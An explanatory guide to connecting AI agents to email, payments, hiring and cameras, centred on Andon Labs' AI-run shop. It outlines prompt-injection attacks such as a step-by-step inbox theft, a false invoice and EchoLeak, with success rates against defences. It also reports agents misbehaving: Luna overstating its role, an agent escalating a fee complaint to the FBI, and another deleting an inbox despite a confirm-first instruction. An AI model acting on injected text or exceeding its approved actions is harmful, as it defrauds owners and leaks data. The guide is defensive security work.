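# Giving AI agents email, phone, cameras, hiring and payments: how it is done and what can go wrong

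## How an AI agent acts on the physical world

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. It has no body, but it can get shelves stocked and walls painted because suppliers, banks and employees act on emails, phone calls, payments and chat messages. A language model can produce all of these once somebody gives it the accounts. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tried this with a shop. It leased a retail space in the city's Cow Hollow district and handed it to an agent, Luna, to stock, staff and run as Andon Market.

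The operator, here Andon Labs, is the person or company that deploys an agent and gives it accounts and money. The developer is the company that trained the model inside the agent, which for Luna's written work is Anthropic. A counterparty is anyone outside the operator that the agent deals with, such as a supplier, customer, job applicant or official.

### One order, from low stock to full shelf

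Suppose a shop like this one is running out of candles. The model can only take in text and images and produce text. The harness, the software around the model that runs the loop and stores the notes, does the rest. It also gives the model tools, which are functions the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as "send email" or "pay". When a sale leaves only two candles in stock, the harness gives the model the operator's standing instructions, the list of tools and the new stock figure. The loop then runs several times.

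1. The model asks to search its notes for the candle supplier. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text in front of the model: an address, the last price, a minimum order of twelve.
2. The model writes an email to the supplier and calls the email tool. The harness sends it. When the supplier answers, perhaps a day later, the harness passes the answer to the model.
3. The model calls the payment tool with an amount and a payee. The operator may have set an approval threshold, a size or kind of action above which a person must agree before it happens. There may also be a spending cap, a limit on payments that the bank, the card issuer or the software enforces whatever the agent decides.
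4. The model sends an employee a chat message about Thursday's delivery and writes a note that the order is on its way.
5. The employee unpacks the box and fills the shelf.

The agent finds out about the last step only if the employee replies, the stock count changes or a camera image shows the candles. If the parcel goes missing and nobody reports it, the agent's notes still show the order as on its way. The harness can keep a log of messages, tool calls and, where available, the model's reasoning, but the log won't show that the parcel is missing either.

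The notes in the first step matter because months of correspondence will not fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. The founders of Andon Labs explained in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from spring 2026, that their first simulated business used a sliding window, in which new text pushes out the oldest. Whatever the agent needs later has to be in memory, meaning notes that the harness keeps outside the context window and that the agent must look up. An agent may still fail to use a tool or note that is available to it. Luna lost track of its scheduling tools, kept the rota in its own files, and closed the shop on weekends for which it had scheduled staff.

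What appears to be one agent can also be several copies running at once. When requests piled up at one of Andon Labs' vending machines, the company split the agent into parallel branches. Each branch held the text of one conversation and shared some memory with the others, so that customers still seemed to be dealing with one agent.

Prompt injection is text or images from an outsider that the agent mistakes for instructions from its operator. It can work because a supplier's email and the operator's orders reach the model through the same context window, and the model can misjudge which has authority. Outsiders can also lie to an agent. When the vending-machine agent held a vote to name a new colleague, one participant persuaded it that every Apple employee backed his suggestion, and it credited him with 164,000 votes.

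### What Andon Labs gave Luna

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson founded Andon Labs in 2023. According to their launch post, the opening of which is reproduced in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the shop is at 2102 Union Street, on a three-year lease. In remarks to Business Insider quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, Petersson said Luna had a limit of $100,000 to create and stock the space, an order to turn a profit, and no direction on what kind of shop it should be.

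The fullest account of the setup is NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, which draws on company documents and interviews with the staff around the opening on 10 April 2026. Luna then ran on two models from different developers. Andon Labs used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for written work because it cost less than the stronger Opus 4.6. For speech it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, which was faster and cheaper than other voice models but more easily confused. A customer at the counter and a supplier reading an email were dealing with different models under the same name, so good conduct in one channel was weak evidence of good conduct in the other.

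NBC News and the founders' interview between them describe these channels:

| Channel | What Luna did with it |
|---|---|
| Email | Wrote to suppliers, artists and reporters |
| Voice | Took orders from customers over a corded phone at the counter; interviewed applicants on Google Meet |
| Security camera | Examined still images of the shop |
| Internet access | Advertised jobs on Indeed; looked for painters on Taskrabbit and Yelp |
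| Credit card | Paid for stock and services |
| iPad with a card payment system | Created the transaction for each sale |
| Slack, a workplace chat program | Gave the employees tasks |

This equipment is all ordinary, and a small business with a human manager already has most of it. The new part is connecting all of it to one agent.

### Who did what

The founders and their staff built the technical infrastructure, opened the bank and email accounts, and wrote the first instructions, which told Luna to hire someone for daily operations, decide what to sell and order the stock. A person signed the lease. Petersson also said that Luna sometimes struggled with permits and other legal matters, and that the company helped. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs itself employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay. As the formal employer, the company signs the employment contracts and owes the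 wages.

Luna researched the neighbourhood and chose to stock board games, candles, coffee, art prints and books, including several on the dangers of advanced AI. It haggled with suppliers, designed the logo and found a painter to put it on the wall. It ordered internet service from AT&T, waste and recycling collection, and an alarm system from the security company ADT. It also ran the hiring of two employees. Leah Stamm, the Andon Labs employee who dealt with Luna most during the setup, told NBC News that it booked the internet installation for eight o'clock on a Sunday morning and only then asked whether she could be there. Luna could commit the company to an appointment by itself, but it still needed a person to open the door for the installer.

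Luna's control over its spending is harder to establish. Petersson told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" but also a cap of about $100,000. The same article reports that the Andon Labs team continued to approve significant purchases. These statements are compatible if Luna makes ordinary purchases alone and a person approves larger ones. But the article gives no figure for "significant", so an outsider cannot tell whether people approved one purchase a month or most of them.

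The $100,000 figure is also ambiguous. Petersson described it as a cap, but Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who described it as a sum Luna had to work with, which had shrunk to $60,000 by September. Unlike a cap on each payment, a budget alone would let an agent lose all the money in one bad transfer. Human approvals seem to have been the guard against that in this shop, but the phrase "full financial autonomy" leaves them out.

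Accounts from the shop floor give people an even larger role. Felix Johnson, one of the clerks, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager". The SFGate reporter concluded that Luna needed people to rubber-stamp every decision, which goes beyond the purchases NBC News described. This was true of the most serious decision so far. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that when Luna recommended dismissing an employee in August, people reviewed and carried out the decision.

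Luna's own descriptions are poor evidence on this question. In its first email to NBC News, it claimed to handle the full business, including signing the lease. Stamm laughed at that and pointed out that some of the documents legally require an ink signature and a notary. The website of the shop, Andon Market, advertised it as the city's first "AI-owned" boutique and called Luna the owner, although Andon Labs had signed the lease. When someone on the forum Hacker News asked for logs that would separate human decisions from the agent's, Luna replied with a blog post, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. In it, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and took broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic doubts to "the Board". That may well be accurate, but only the logs could confirm it.

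### From a simulated vending machine to a shop and a café

Andon Labs moved from a simulation to a real shop in stages. In February 2025 it released Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year, emails suppliers, pays a daily fee for its spot, and is scored in dollars. One early model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave up on the business and, when the $2 fee was still being charged, tried to report it to the FBI as cybercrime. The company then put a physical machine in Anthropic's office, using nearly the same code with the simulated parts replaced. Its agent, Claudius, took requests over Slack and lost money before later models made the machine profitable. Because AI companies were slow to allow extras such as a camera, Andon Labs built an agent called Bengt for its own office. Bengt had a phone number, a camera, a terminal for writing code, internet access, and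 no set limits on email or spending, and the staff watched it closely. Luna's shop followed in April 2026, and within weeks so did a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, noted that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The founders had also considered San Francisco for the café, but estimated that permits would take four months there, compared with two weeks in Stockholm.

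The simulation could not reproduce how real customers would behave. Backlund and Petersson expected Claudius to study sales figures and adjust the snacks, but people at Anthropic asked it for odd speciality items. Those requests produced most of what the company learned. Each later step brought in another group whose behaviour nobody had scripted: employees, landlords' neighbours walking in off the street, and Swedish permit offices.

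The shop was still open in mid-September 2026, but Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, like SFGate, found that it was running at a loss. Andon Labs had turned the software behind the shop into a product called Pion, which lets other people hand a business to agents with email, phone, banking and a browser. It announced Pion that month as a research preview with a waiting list. Another Andon Labs project, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent businesses and compete for real profit. Its page listed fifteen businesses, which had each lost between $18 and $503 and made no more than four sales.

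### Research or publicity

Backlund told Good Morning America, in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, that the aim was to understand how AI models behave in situations the company expects to become common. He told NBC News that people should see that an AI can hire and manage humans, and form an opinion on whether they want that. In the podcast interview, the founders said they want to collect the ways in which an AI employer treats people badly, so that later systems can avoid them. The company takes a more commercial tone in *Andon Labs*, its recruitment page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, where it promises "Safe Autonomous Organizations without humans in the loop".

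Critics doubt that the shop serves any of this. Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose in it except marketing for the start-up, and admitted that his own article, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, was helping with that marketing. The painter of the shop's mural told NBC News they did not want to publicize the lab, its AI supplier or its investors. The SFGate reporter argued that an experiment set up this way could not yield proper results.

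The founders concede part of the case. They told Latent Space that they pick projects by asking what would be fun, and choose the next kind of business by what tells the story best. They also accepted that one shop and one café are too few to show statistically which models make a profit. They defend the record of behaviour, and here the critics' charge seems too strong. Reporters saw several of the failures, and a company that only wanted advertising would hardly publicise an agent that closes its own shop by mistake. But because the company selects for good stories, its record of striking incidents is a bad guide to how often they happen.

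The dispute matters more now that Andon Labs offers Pion to others, because the shop also serves as a demonstration of the platform. Andon Labs says it opened Pion because outsiders can run far more experiments, in more trades, than it could alone. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary by technews (2026), the company acknowledged in the same announcement that large numbers of unattended businesses would mean more accidents, and argued that strong automated monitoring has to come first.

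## Deciding which tools to connect and what needs approval

Anyone who hands a business to an agent has to decide what the agent may do with each tool without approval. Four questions help with this.

- Can someone undo the action? If so, a person can check it afterwards. If not, the check has to come first.
- Can strangers put text or images in front of the agent through this tool? Each tool that lets them do so is a way in for prompt injection, and for ordinary lies.
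- What is the most it can cost? A typical email to a supplier costs nothing, but an email can also accept an order for 5,000 candles.
- Whom does it affect outside the business? A bad stock order hurts the owner, who chose to use an agent. A bad rejection hurts an applicant who may not have known about the agent, and the loss never appears in the shop's accounts.

Reading and acting are separate permissions, so an agent can have access to read all the mail without being able to send any. The answers below are for a small shop that hasn't yet set any caps or approvals.

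| Permission | Can someone undo it? | Can strangers reach the agent through it? | Most it can cost | People outside the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email: read | Nothing to undo | Yes, anyone with the address | Everything private in the inbox, if the agent can also send | Everyone who has written to the shop |
| Email: send | No | Only if it also reads the replies | Whatever the message agrees to | Recipients |
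| Phone: listen | Nothing to undo | Yes, any caller | Callers' private details | Callers |
| Phone: speak | No, only correct it later | Yes, during the call | Whatever the agent agrees to aloud | Callers and the people it rings |
| Cameras: view | Nothing to undo | Yes, anyone who holds up a written sign | A privacy claim, if images get out | Customers and passers-by |
| Cameras: share or delete images | Rarely | No | A privacy claim, or lost evidence of a theft | The people in the pictures |
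| Hiring: read applications | Nothing to undo | Yes, applicants write them | A leak of personal data | Applicants |
| Hiring: offer, reject, dismiss | Seldom without harm | No | Wages and legal claims | Applicants, and workers who lose their income |
| Payments: see the account | Nothing to undo | Slightly, through payment references | Details that a thief could use | Suppliers and customers listed there |
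| Payments: pay | Sometimes, after a dispute | No | The whole balance or credit limit | Payees |

In the table, most of the reading permissions let strangers reach the agent, while most of the damage comes from the acting permissions. The main danger arises when one agent holds both kinds, so judging each tool by itself misses it. Tools can also combine in ways nobody planned. Andon Labs told Latent Space that its office agent, Bengt, which had a camera and could spend money freely, traded Amazon purchases for face-recognition training data.

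### Why tools are riskier together than apart

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who helped name prompt injection, described the most familiar bad combination of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An outsider can trick an agent that has all three into handing over the private data.

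An ordinary inbox is enough. Old mail is private, anyone can write new mail, and the agent can reply. A theft then goes like this:

1. A stranger emails the shop with a message meant for the agent. In Willison's example, it asks for the owner's password-reset emails.
2. The model mistakes the request for an order from its operator and finds the emails.
3. It forwards them, and the stranger can take over the accounts they belong to.

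The theft fails if the agent never sees the stranger's message, has no private mail to search, or can't send to an unknown address.

If the agent also has a payment card, the stranger can send a false invoice and the agent could pay it. The business would lose money even though no private data had left the inbox. In a later post, *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that his trifecta covers only data theft, and praised a newer rule from the technology company Meta for covering more.

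Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally. To change state is to alter something outside the model, such as a booking or a bank balance.

If a job needs all of A, B and C, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does. Meta adapted this idea from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the software underneath the Chrome browser. That rule, which Willison (2025) traced to 2019 in *Chromium Docs*, lets code combine any two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, but not all three.

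In the invoice fraud, the agent reads the stranger's email (A), can access the card account (B) and pays (C). Meta describes three remedies for an email assistant, and they also apply to a shop.

Without A, the agent reads mail only from known suppliers. The false invoice never reaches it, but new customers get no answer, and a thief who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can still reach it. Without B, the agent answers strangers but has no access to old mail or a working payment card, so it can give the opening hours but can't buy stock. With C restricted, the agent reads everything, but a person approves each email and payment, or the software accepts only recipients on a fixed list. Meta suggests restricting C for a travel assistant that books and pays.

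OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, also restricts sending by limiting the outgoing web requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed it because it appears to enforce the limit with fixed rules rather than an AI system that an attacker could trick. Injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode.

A shop could split the work between two agents, one that talks to the public and another that holds the payment card. That helps only if very little passes between them. If the first agent forwards a customer's whole message, the agent with the card still reads a stranger's text. Passing only a product code and a quantity leaves much less room for an attack. Memory can also carry a stranger's text from one session to the next. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, but a note that the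 agent copied from a stranger's email on Monday may be back in its context window on Tuesday.

### Objections to the two rules

People want agents largely for the combination that the rules warn against, which is why a Hacker News commenter, bradleybuda, called the lethal trifecta "the productive trifecta". An agent that couldn't read strangers' mail, use accounts or take actions could hardly run a shop. Meta says an agent may have all three properties if it is supervised, but ares623, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *New prompt injection papers*, doubted that the supervision would be real. A reviewer who lacks knowledge or has too much work will approve everything, and the agent then effectively has all three properties without real supervision. Meta concedes part of this, noting that a design that follows its rules can still fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning.

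Willison himself objected that Meta's diagram first labelled agents with A and C but not B "safe". He pointed out that an agent acting on a stranger's text can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only where nothing important can break. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule much stricter for a shop. A payment card, a staff rota and the power to dismiss someone all count as sensitive systems, so an agent that runs a shop has B from the start, and under the rule its operator must limit either what it reads or what it does.

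Others in the thread wanted a technical fix that separates instructions from outside text. Willison replied that this was difficult but not impossible, and pointed to CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design.

Models may also become so good at resisting prompt injection that neither rule matters, but the evidence from 2025 was discouraging. As Willison recounts, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most defences had found almost no successful attacks. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated every defence.

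Results from August 2026 are far better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of programming agents by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with an automated safety check, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. However, the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the attacks did not adapt to their targets as those of Nasr and colleagues did. Attackers have plenty of chances to adapt to a shop's agent, because it answers at the same address for months and a stranger can try one message, study the reply and try another. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before calling the problem solved, and an operator has good reason to wait for it too. An operator can reasonably expect fewer successful injections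 than in 2025, but still has good reason to limit what a successful one could do.

### Five ways to limit an agent's authority

| Limit | Time it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No access | A person does the whole job | Detours, such as asking an employee to make the payment |
| Drafts only | Someone reads every draft, and work waits until they do | Errors that the reader skims past |
| Approval above a threshold | Someone reads the requests that qualify | Harm below the threshold, including a large purchase split into small ones |
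| Hard cap | A few minutes to set, and more whenever a good purchase exceeds it | Waste within the cap, and any harm that costs no money |
| Free action, later review | Someone reads the log on a schedule | Nothing in the log, perhaps, but the review comes too late for anything irreversible |

The four questions show which limit suits each action. Later review is enough for a change to the stock list, which is cheap and easy to reverse. Routine payments to known suppliers can go ahead under a cap. A job offer or a dismissal needs a person's approval every time. A dollar threshold alone would miss the dismissal, because sending the message costs nothing, so the rule should also list the kinds of action that need approval. The threshold itself should be a specific figure. Andon Labs approved "significant" purchases for Luna, a term that doesn't specify an amount.

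The harness, the bank or the card issuer has to enforce the limit, because an instruction to the agent is not enough. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). If the harness blocks every deletion until someone approves it, the emails will still be there even if the model overlooks the instruction.

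### What people catch when they approve

Approval requests protect a business only if somebody reads them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default used to ask before running each command.

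Anthropic found that users approved 97% of those requests. This alone shows little, since most of the commands were probably harmless. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

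Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate classifier that examines each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). The human testers caught only 6 of the commands it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

These numbers may not apply directly to a shop. The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, whereas an owner looking at a $4,000 invoice would probably take more care. Anthropic also sells the product that did best. But the drop over the course of a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers' motives were the same at the start as at the end.

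The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and 7% of the attacks that the research company Apollo Research designed to get past it, even after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Its classifier for Claude Code is built to judge programming commands, so a shop that wanted an automated check on job offers or supplier contracts would have to test a classifier on those documents.

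Asking people to approve whole plans may use their attention better than asking them to approve single actions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, compared with 3% of the single requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but they show that people were reading the plans. For a shop, this favours asking the owner to approve next week's stock order as a whole rather than fifteen separate emails about it.

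### An example with sixty actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions a day that might need approval, and a person needs 3 minutes to read each one properly.

| | Approve all 60 | Approve the 5 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Time per day | 180 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time per 30 days | 90 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Actions that run unread | 0 | 55 |

Requiring approval for every action would be safer if the owner read each request carefully, but few owners will spend three hours a day on that. If they approve each request after ten seconds, all 60 take 10 minutes, which is less time than 5 careful readings, and the most dangerous request may arrive when they are paying the least attention. Requiring approval for everything also slows the agent down. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions once an automated check had replaced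 most requests. An agent that asks at midnight for permission to answer a customer may wait until morning.

Requiring approval for only five actions has two weak points. The first is that nobody reads the other 55. If each could be a payment of up to $50, the agent could spend $2,750 in a day without asking anyone. Capping unapproved payments at $300 a day would limit the loss to that amount.

Fixed rules in the harness should decide which actions need approval, not the agent, because an agent that has mistaken a stranger's email for a legitimate instruction will probably describe the resulting action as routine. The rules could require approval for any payment to a new payee, any job offer or dismissal, any message to more than twenty people and any camera image leaving the shop. For a payment, the reviewer should see the payee, the amount and the original invoice as well as the agent's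 summary, since the summary may be misleading if the agent was deceived. If the rules regularly produce twenty requests a day instead of five, it is better to remove one of the agent's permissions than to review the requests faster.

### Separate accounts for the agent

The agent should have its own mailbox, payment card and login to each service, with only the permissions its work requires. Lending it the owner's accounts is quicker, but then the records can't show whether the owner or the agent did something, and the owner can't shut the agent out without changing her own passwords. Anyone who takes over the agent also gets access to everything the owner can reach.

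Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, reported that some owners of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, had left its control page open to the internet. According to Krebs on Security, an outsider could then read every credential the agent used, meaning the passwords and digital keys that let it into other services. A quick search turned up hundreds of exposed installations. Willison advises programmers that any credential an agent can access should belong to an account with a strict spending limit, and this advice also suits a shop. The model can't reveal a card number it was never given, so it is better still if the harness keeps the number and the model can only call the payment tool.

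The fullest official guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It includes a hypothetical case similar to a shop's situation. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, gains all of the agent's permissions, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted name.

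The agencies trace this kind of failure to permissions that are too broad, and to keys that never change or that several agents share. They also warn against software that checks a permission once at start-up and never again. Their main rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Luna's job was too large by that standard, because hiring involves applicants' personal data and people's income and is hard to call low-risk. The guidance is mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, but there are few better standards for a small business to use.

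The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the co-authors, has since gone further. In May it said that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its operator can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. After several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the centre added interim advice on 20 August. SC Media UK reports that this advice calls for a distinct identity for each agent, credentials that expire quickly, and network connections that stay closed unless listed as necessary. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* adds that an operator must be able to "pull the plug" quickly. A shop therefore needs to know beforehand how to freeze the card, block the mailbox and stop the harness, and to have someone on duty who can do all three. Formal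 guidance will replace the August advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The United States has no finished standard for agent identity yet. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. In a post drawing on the responses, NIST observed that many of the risky practices have troubled identity systems for decades. Operators can therefore stop sharing passwords with agents before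 the new standard is finished.

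## Giving the agent an email account

Email needs no special equipment, and nearly every supplier, official and job applicant already uses it. It also lets anyone who knows the address send text to the agent. An operator has to decide whose mailbox the agent uses, what it may do there, who can write to it and whom it can write to.

### Its own address or a person's mailbox

An agent that runs a shop should have its own email address, just as it should have its own account with every other service. This matters more with email, because a person's mailbox holds years of private correspondence and receives password resets for other services, while a new one contains only the shop's correspondence. According to Krebs on Security, Jamieson O'Reilly, the security tester who found the exposed OpenClaw installations, warned that an intruder could also write to the owner's contacts in the owner's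 name.

Even an agent that sorts a person's own mail can often work from a separate address. The owner can set a rule that forwards copies of certain messages, such as those from suppliers, to the agent's address, so the agent can't read the rest of the owner's mail.

The sender's name can also affect whom recipients blame for an unwelcome email. AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run a group of agents on internet-connected computers since April 2025 and gives each one an account with Google's office software. The agents write under the names of their models. When one of them sent an unwelcome email signed "Claude Opus 4.5", some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the project. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, called naming the agents this way a bad design choice. A shop's agent should write from the shop's domain,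 with a signature that names a person who deals with complaints. The harness can add the signature to every message, so that including it doesn't depend on the agent.

### Reading, drafting, sending and deleting

| Right | Main risk | A reasonable start for a small shop |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Strangers' text reaches the model, and so does private mail | The agent's own mailbox only |
| Draft | Wasted effort if nobody reads the drafts | No limit |
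| Send | Nobody can take the message back | Free for routine replies; approval for new recipients and official filings |
| Delete | Lost records | None; the agent archives instead |

An operator can withhold one of these rights, such as sending or deleting, only if the agent gets email through a tool with separate functions. The AI Village agents used Gmail's ordinary web page and clicked the buttons as a person would, and anyone logged in to that page can read, send and delete. Using the page was also slow. Claude Opus 4.5 needed four sessions to address, write and send one message. Even with a proper tool, the mail provider's permission to write drafts may include permission to send, in which case the harness has to block sending.

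A shop's agent rarely needs to delete an email. Archiving clears a message from the inbox just as well, and an old email may be the only record of a promise that a supplier later tries to enforce.

### Who can write to the agent

Krebs on Security says that controlling who and what can talk to an agent is a core principle of securing it. That conflicts with running a shop, where customers need to be able to reach the agent. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, a customer who wanted to give away free coffee emailed an offer to the Stockholm café, and Mona, the agent that runs it, negotiated a deal in which he paid $952 for 300 redeemable codes. A mailbox that accepted email only from known suppliers would have blocked his offer.

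A compromise is to accept everyone's mail but limit what the agent can do with some of it. For example, it might answer known suppliers freely but only draft replies to strangers. Anyone can type a supplier's name into the sender line, so recognizing a known supplier has to depend on the mail provider's check that the message came from the supplier's domain.

Incoming mail also costs money, since developers charge for the text a model reads. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that on many days the charges for Mona's model matched or exceeded the café's revenue. A stranger could add to such a bill by sending thousands of long emails, without deceiving the agent. A daily limit on how many messages the agent reads from one unknown sender prevents this and also gives an attacker fewer attempts to deceive the agent.

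### Whom it can write to, and how often

A limit on volume and a limit on new recipients prevent different problems. The writer of the blog AI Weirdness got six emails within a minute from an agent she had never contacted. Even a loose limit on volume would have stopped most of them.

A daily sending limit would not have stopped the AI Village agents. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four of them tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. The project runs only on weekdays, so each agent averaged seven or eight emails a day, about what a quiet office worker sends. But the agents were writing to strangers, so if a person had been required to approve each new recipient, that person would have noticed the campaign on its first day. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so an alert for repeated undeliverable messages is useful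 too, and it is easy to set up.

The agent should also have a limit on repeated messages to someone who hasn't answered. The simulated vending-machine agent that reported a $2 fee to the FBI got no reply, because Andon Labs had not programmed one. The company's founders told Latent Space that the agent then wrote again in capitals, with subject lines about urgent notification of unauthorized charges.

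A small shop might start by limiting the agent to 40 outgoing emails a day and two unanswered messages in a row to the same person, and requiring approval for every new recipient. These figures are guesses, and the operator should adjust them after reviewing what the agent sends for a few weeks.

### What one hostile email can do

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, leak confidential company data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could send an employee an email that looked like normal business. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could pass the data to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything, and Copilot's answer gave no hint that a stranger's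 email had influenced it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. The company found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind. That is right in that the product was real and widely used, but nobody is known to have lost data.

EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter for hostile instructions in email. Copilot could not send email, but data could still leave by another route. Letting an agent draft email but not send it therefore does not prevent every leak, and the operator also has to consider the agent's other connections to the internet.

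Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating outside text from internal documents. They report that Microsoft's fixes included options to keep outside email away from Copilot in some situations, which makes the assistant safer but less useful. A shop's agent has to read outside email, so it is better to keep internal documents away from it. The agent can answer a question about candles without access to the payroll. This removes private data, one of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

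### How attempts add up

In the Trajectory Labs test from August 2026, none of 720 attacks on recent Claude models succeeded, while 5.83% of those on GPT-5.6 Sol did. The test used programming work, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the same models would handle a shop's mail.

Even a low success rate becomes a problem if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each hostile message succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* messages all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one message in 1,000 succeeds and an attacker sends 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

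| Chance per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

At a success rate of 5.83%, an attacker needs twelve messages to have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. No successes in 720 attempts is a much better result, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate were one in 1,000, 720 independent attempts would still all fail about 49% of the time.

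Real attempts are not independent, so the true risk can be higher or lower than the formula gives. An average of one success in 1,000 could mean that every message has the same small chance, or that one wording always works and the other 999 never do. In the second case, resending a failed message is useless, but an attacker who finds the right wording can keep using it against every agent with the same model and setup. EchoLeak was closer to the second case, because the same flaw was open in Copilot until Microsoft fixed it.

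Attackers also learn from failed attempts, which is why the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues did so well. Operators can learn from these attempts too, and block a sender or fix a flaw, but only if somebody notices them. An agent that doesn't answer suspicious mail gives an attacker less to learn from than one that explains why it refused.

The 63% illustrates how a success rate that seems negligible for one email may matter for an address that stays open for years, but it is not a forecast for any particular shop.

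### The agent that emptied an inbox

An agent can also damage a mailbox without any attacker. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted the email of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, after she had told it to confirm first. The fullest account is Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

For weeks, Yue had used the agent on a small test mailbox she called a toy inbox, telling it to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her decision. She then gave it the same instruction for her real inbox, which held so much mail that the agent's context window filled up. OpenClaw made room by compressing the earlier text, a step called compaction, and Yue's instruction to wait was lost. The model then went on tidying the inbox without asking her.

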